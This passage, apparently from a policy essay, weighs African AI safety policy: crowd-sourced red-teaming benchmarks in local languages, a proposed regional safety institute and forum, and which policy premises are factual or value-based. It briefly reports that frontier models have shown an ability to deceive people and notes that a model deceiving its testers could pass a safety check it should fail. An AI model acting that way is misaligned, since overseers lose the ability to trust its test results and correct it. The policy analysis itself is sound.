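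Some measures would address both present harms and catastrophic risk. If hospitals had to report serious computer failures, one extra question on the form about suspected AI involvement could reveal a faulty diagnostic tool or the first signs of an AI-assisted attack. Testers who already check a chatbot's medical advice in Swahili could add questions about poisons and hacking, provided they kept any dangerous answers secret.

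Local-language testing can also draw on many volunteers. The mobile industry association GSMA supported a competition in which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make AI models misbehave. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that the competition yielded 4,216 verified tests. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that they were published on 29 July 2026 in languages including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. A regulator in Kenya or Nigeria could use such tests without first building a large laboratory.

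Because these measures cost little, scarce resources are a weaker reason for leaving out catastrophic risk altogether. A government can reasonably spend most of its safety budget on present harms and still address catastrophic risk in its strategy, starting with a few extra test questions.

### African proposals for a regional agenda

Segun and colleagues make the most complete proposal for the continent, in five parts:

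- an approach based on human rights that puts the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute to test local models, study risks and seek the computing power to evaluate frontier models
- public education about AI, from schools to ministries
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

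The forum would meet yearly, publish a report on risks and incidents, develop model regulations and negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of African users. Joint negotiation could be its most useful function, because a company that ignored a request from Rwanda alone might answer one from 55 governments.

The plan addresses present harms better than catastrophic risks. The early warning system would monitor for fake content and mass manipulation, not for signs that a model can help make a biological weapon. The passage under a heading that includes "loss of control" covers autonomous drones, armed groups that might seize military AI, and extremist propaganda, but not an AI system that resists correction. The proposed institute could study that danger, since its remit includes large-scale risks, but Segun and colleagues do not make it a priority.

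Data from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries, 41 of them African, suggest that much work remains. Only 11 of the African countries, or 26.8 per cent, showed any activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability" by the government or anyone else. Kenya was the only one with evidence in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and work by other organisations. However, the data run from November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss every text compared here except Rwanda's. The index also counts ordinary reliability as safety, so a country could score well without addressing advanced AI.

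In a more recent study, Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, and the strategies or frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They rated how prominent development and safety were in each. Every strategy received "high" for development. For safety, Nigeria's received "high", those of Kenya, Rwanda and the Union "medium-high", and South Africa's "medium". The safety ratings measure the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management in general, so Nigeria's "high" does not mean that its strategy prepares for catastrophe. They found little attention to the dangers of increasingly capable AI in any of the material.

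Orembo also wants a regional safety institute operating through the African Union, because African countries differ greatly in what they can afford and few could build their own laboratory for advanced testing. Kenya could contribute experience from the international network and from the regulatory sandbox its Communications Authority has set up. She wants civil society groups involved too, because they often hear about harms before officials do.

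Such a body's independence would depend partly on its host. Some researchers have called for a safety task force under the Africa AI Council, which the Kigali declaration planned. But Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* says the Council will probably avoid supporting heavy regulation because it emphasizes innovation. A task force there might find it awkward to report that a model used by one of the Council's partners was dangerous. The African Union's own institutions would be a safer host, although they have been slow to carry out the safety work already planned.

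### How remote the hazards are

"Remote" can mean far away, far in the future or unlikely. Events in 2026 weakened the first two claims more than the third.

The most capable models are within reach of African users. Ireri and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The project is meant to help overstretched health workers, and it may save lives. But a fault in one company's models could then affect many clinics at once, including some with no specialist to notice it.

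Orembo reports that scientists at the Geneva meeting in July warned that frontier models had already shown one of the abilities behind these worries, the ability to deceive people. Deception matters for loss of control because a model that deceives its testers can pass a safety check it should have failed. By December, a Kenyan government committee had proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and South Africa had joined other countries in calling for human control of advanced AI. Both governments were therefore treating some of these hazards as current problems.

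Earlier forecasts also gave governments little reason to wait. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published in December 2024, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expected AI to outperform people at many economically useful tasks within five to ten years. The early end of that range falls before Kenya's strategy expires. One of the six dangers they describe for the Global South is catastrophe from misaligned AI, possibly including human extinction. The others are economic decline, worse armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation and the loss of cultural independence.

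The 2026 evidence is enough to reject the claim that African governments can safely wait until their current strategies expire. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Misleading a tester in an experiment is much less serious than bringing down a power grid, and a committee's preparations for an attack don't show that one will happen. The evidence also does not establish how much governments should spend.

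A preliminary report from the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, presented in Geneva, also provided new evidence for Orembo's priorities. It included cases in which software translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Such an error could kill a patient even if the software has no advanced abilities and nobody intends harm. The panel also found that AI is least predictable in settings with few resources, which is a reason to test for both kinds of danger there.

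### Which premises are facts and which are values

Much of the dispute concerns facts that governments could investigate. The rest depends on how they value different people, times and kinds of harm.

| Premise | Kind | How to test it, or what it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI already harms many Africans | Factual | Regular surveys that ask a random sample of people about harm from AI |
| Work on catastrophe takes money from present harms | Factual | Compare the cost of separate tests with that of adding questions to existing ones |
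| Countries that only use AI cannot make it safer | Factual | Track whether developers fix faults that African testers report |
| Weak services would make an attack more damaging | Factual | Run the same emergency exercise in hospitals with different resources |
| Early preparation brings influence over global rules | Factual | Compare how often proposals from members and non-members of the testing network succeed |
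| Catastrophe is too unlikely to plan for | Partly factual | Model tests and incident records can inform the odds; what counts as "too unlikely" is a value judgement |
| Sudden disasters deserve priority over slow harms | Value | How people weigh speed, scale and the chance of recovery |
| Countries that did not build the models should not pay to test them | Value | What people consider a fair division of costs |

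Suppose Kenya had $500,000 to spend on one of two projects. The first would certainly prevent 2,000 unfair loan refusals. The second would halve a 2 per cent yearly risk of an attack that shut down mobile money for a week. Two officials could accept all these invented figures and still choose differently. One might put the borrowers first because their loss is certain, while the other might think that even a small risk to millions of people matters more.

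Researchers disagree about how much weight to give slow harms. Ireri and colleagues exclude harms such as 1,000 deaths spread over a decade from their definition of severe risk because societies may find it easier to manage them and recover. That is partly a factual claim, and it may be wrong for a family that loses its income and never regains it. Orembo's idea of slow violence gives such losses much more weight. A Kenyan definition of AI safety could include both sudden and slow harms but record them separately, so that neither a rare disaster nor thousands of smaller injuries would hide the other.

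It seems unfair to charge Kenyan taxpayers for finding faults in a Californian company's product, but refusing to test it would leave Kenyans exposed to those faults. Ireri and colleagues recommend that frontier developers give African researchers grants for computing power, access to models and technical help. A government could make such support a condition of a large public contract and reserve the right to publish the test results.
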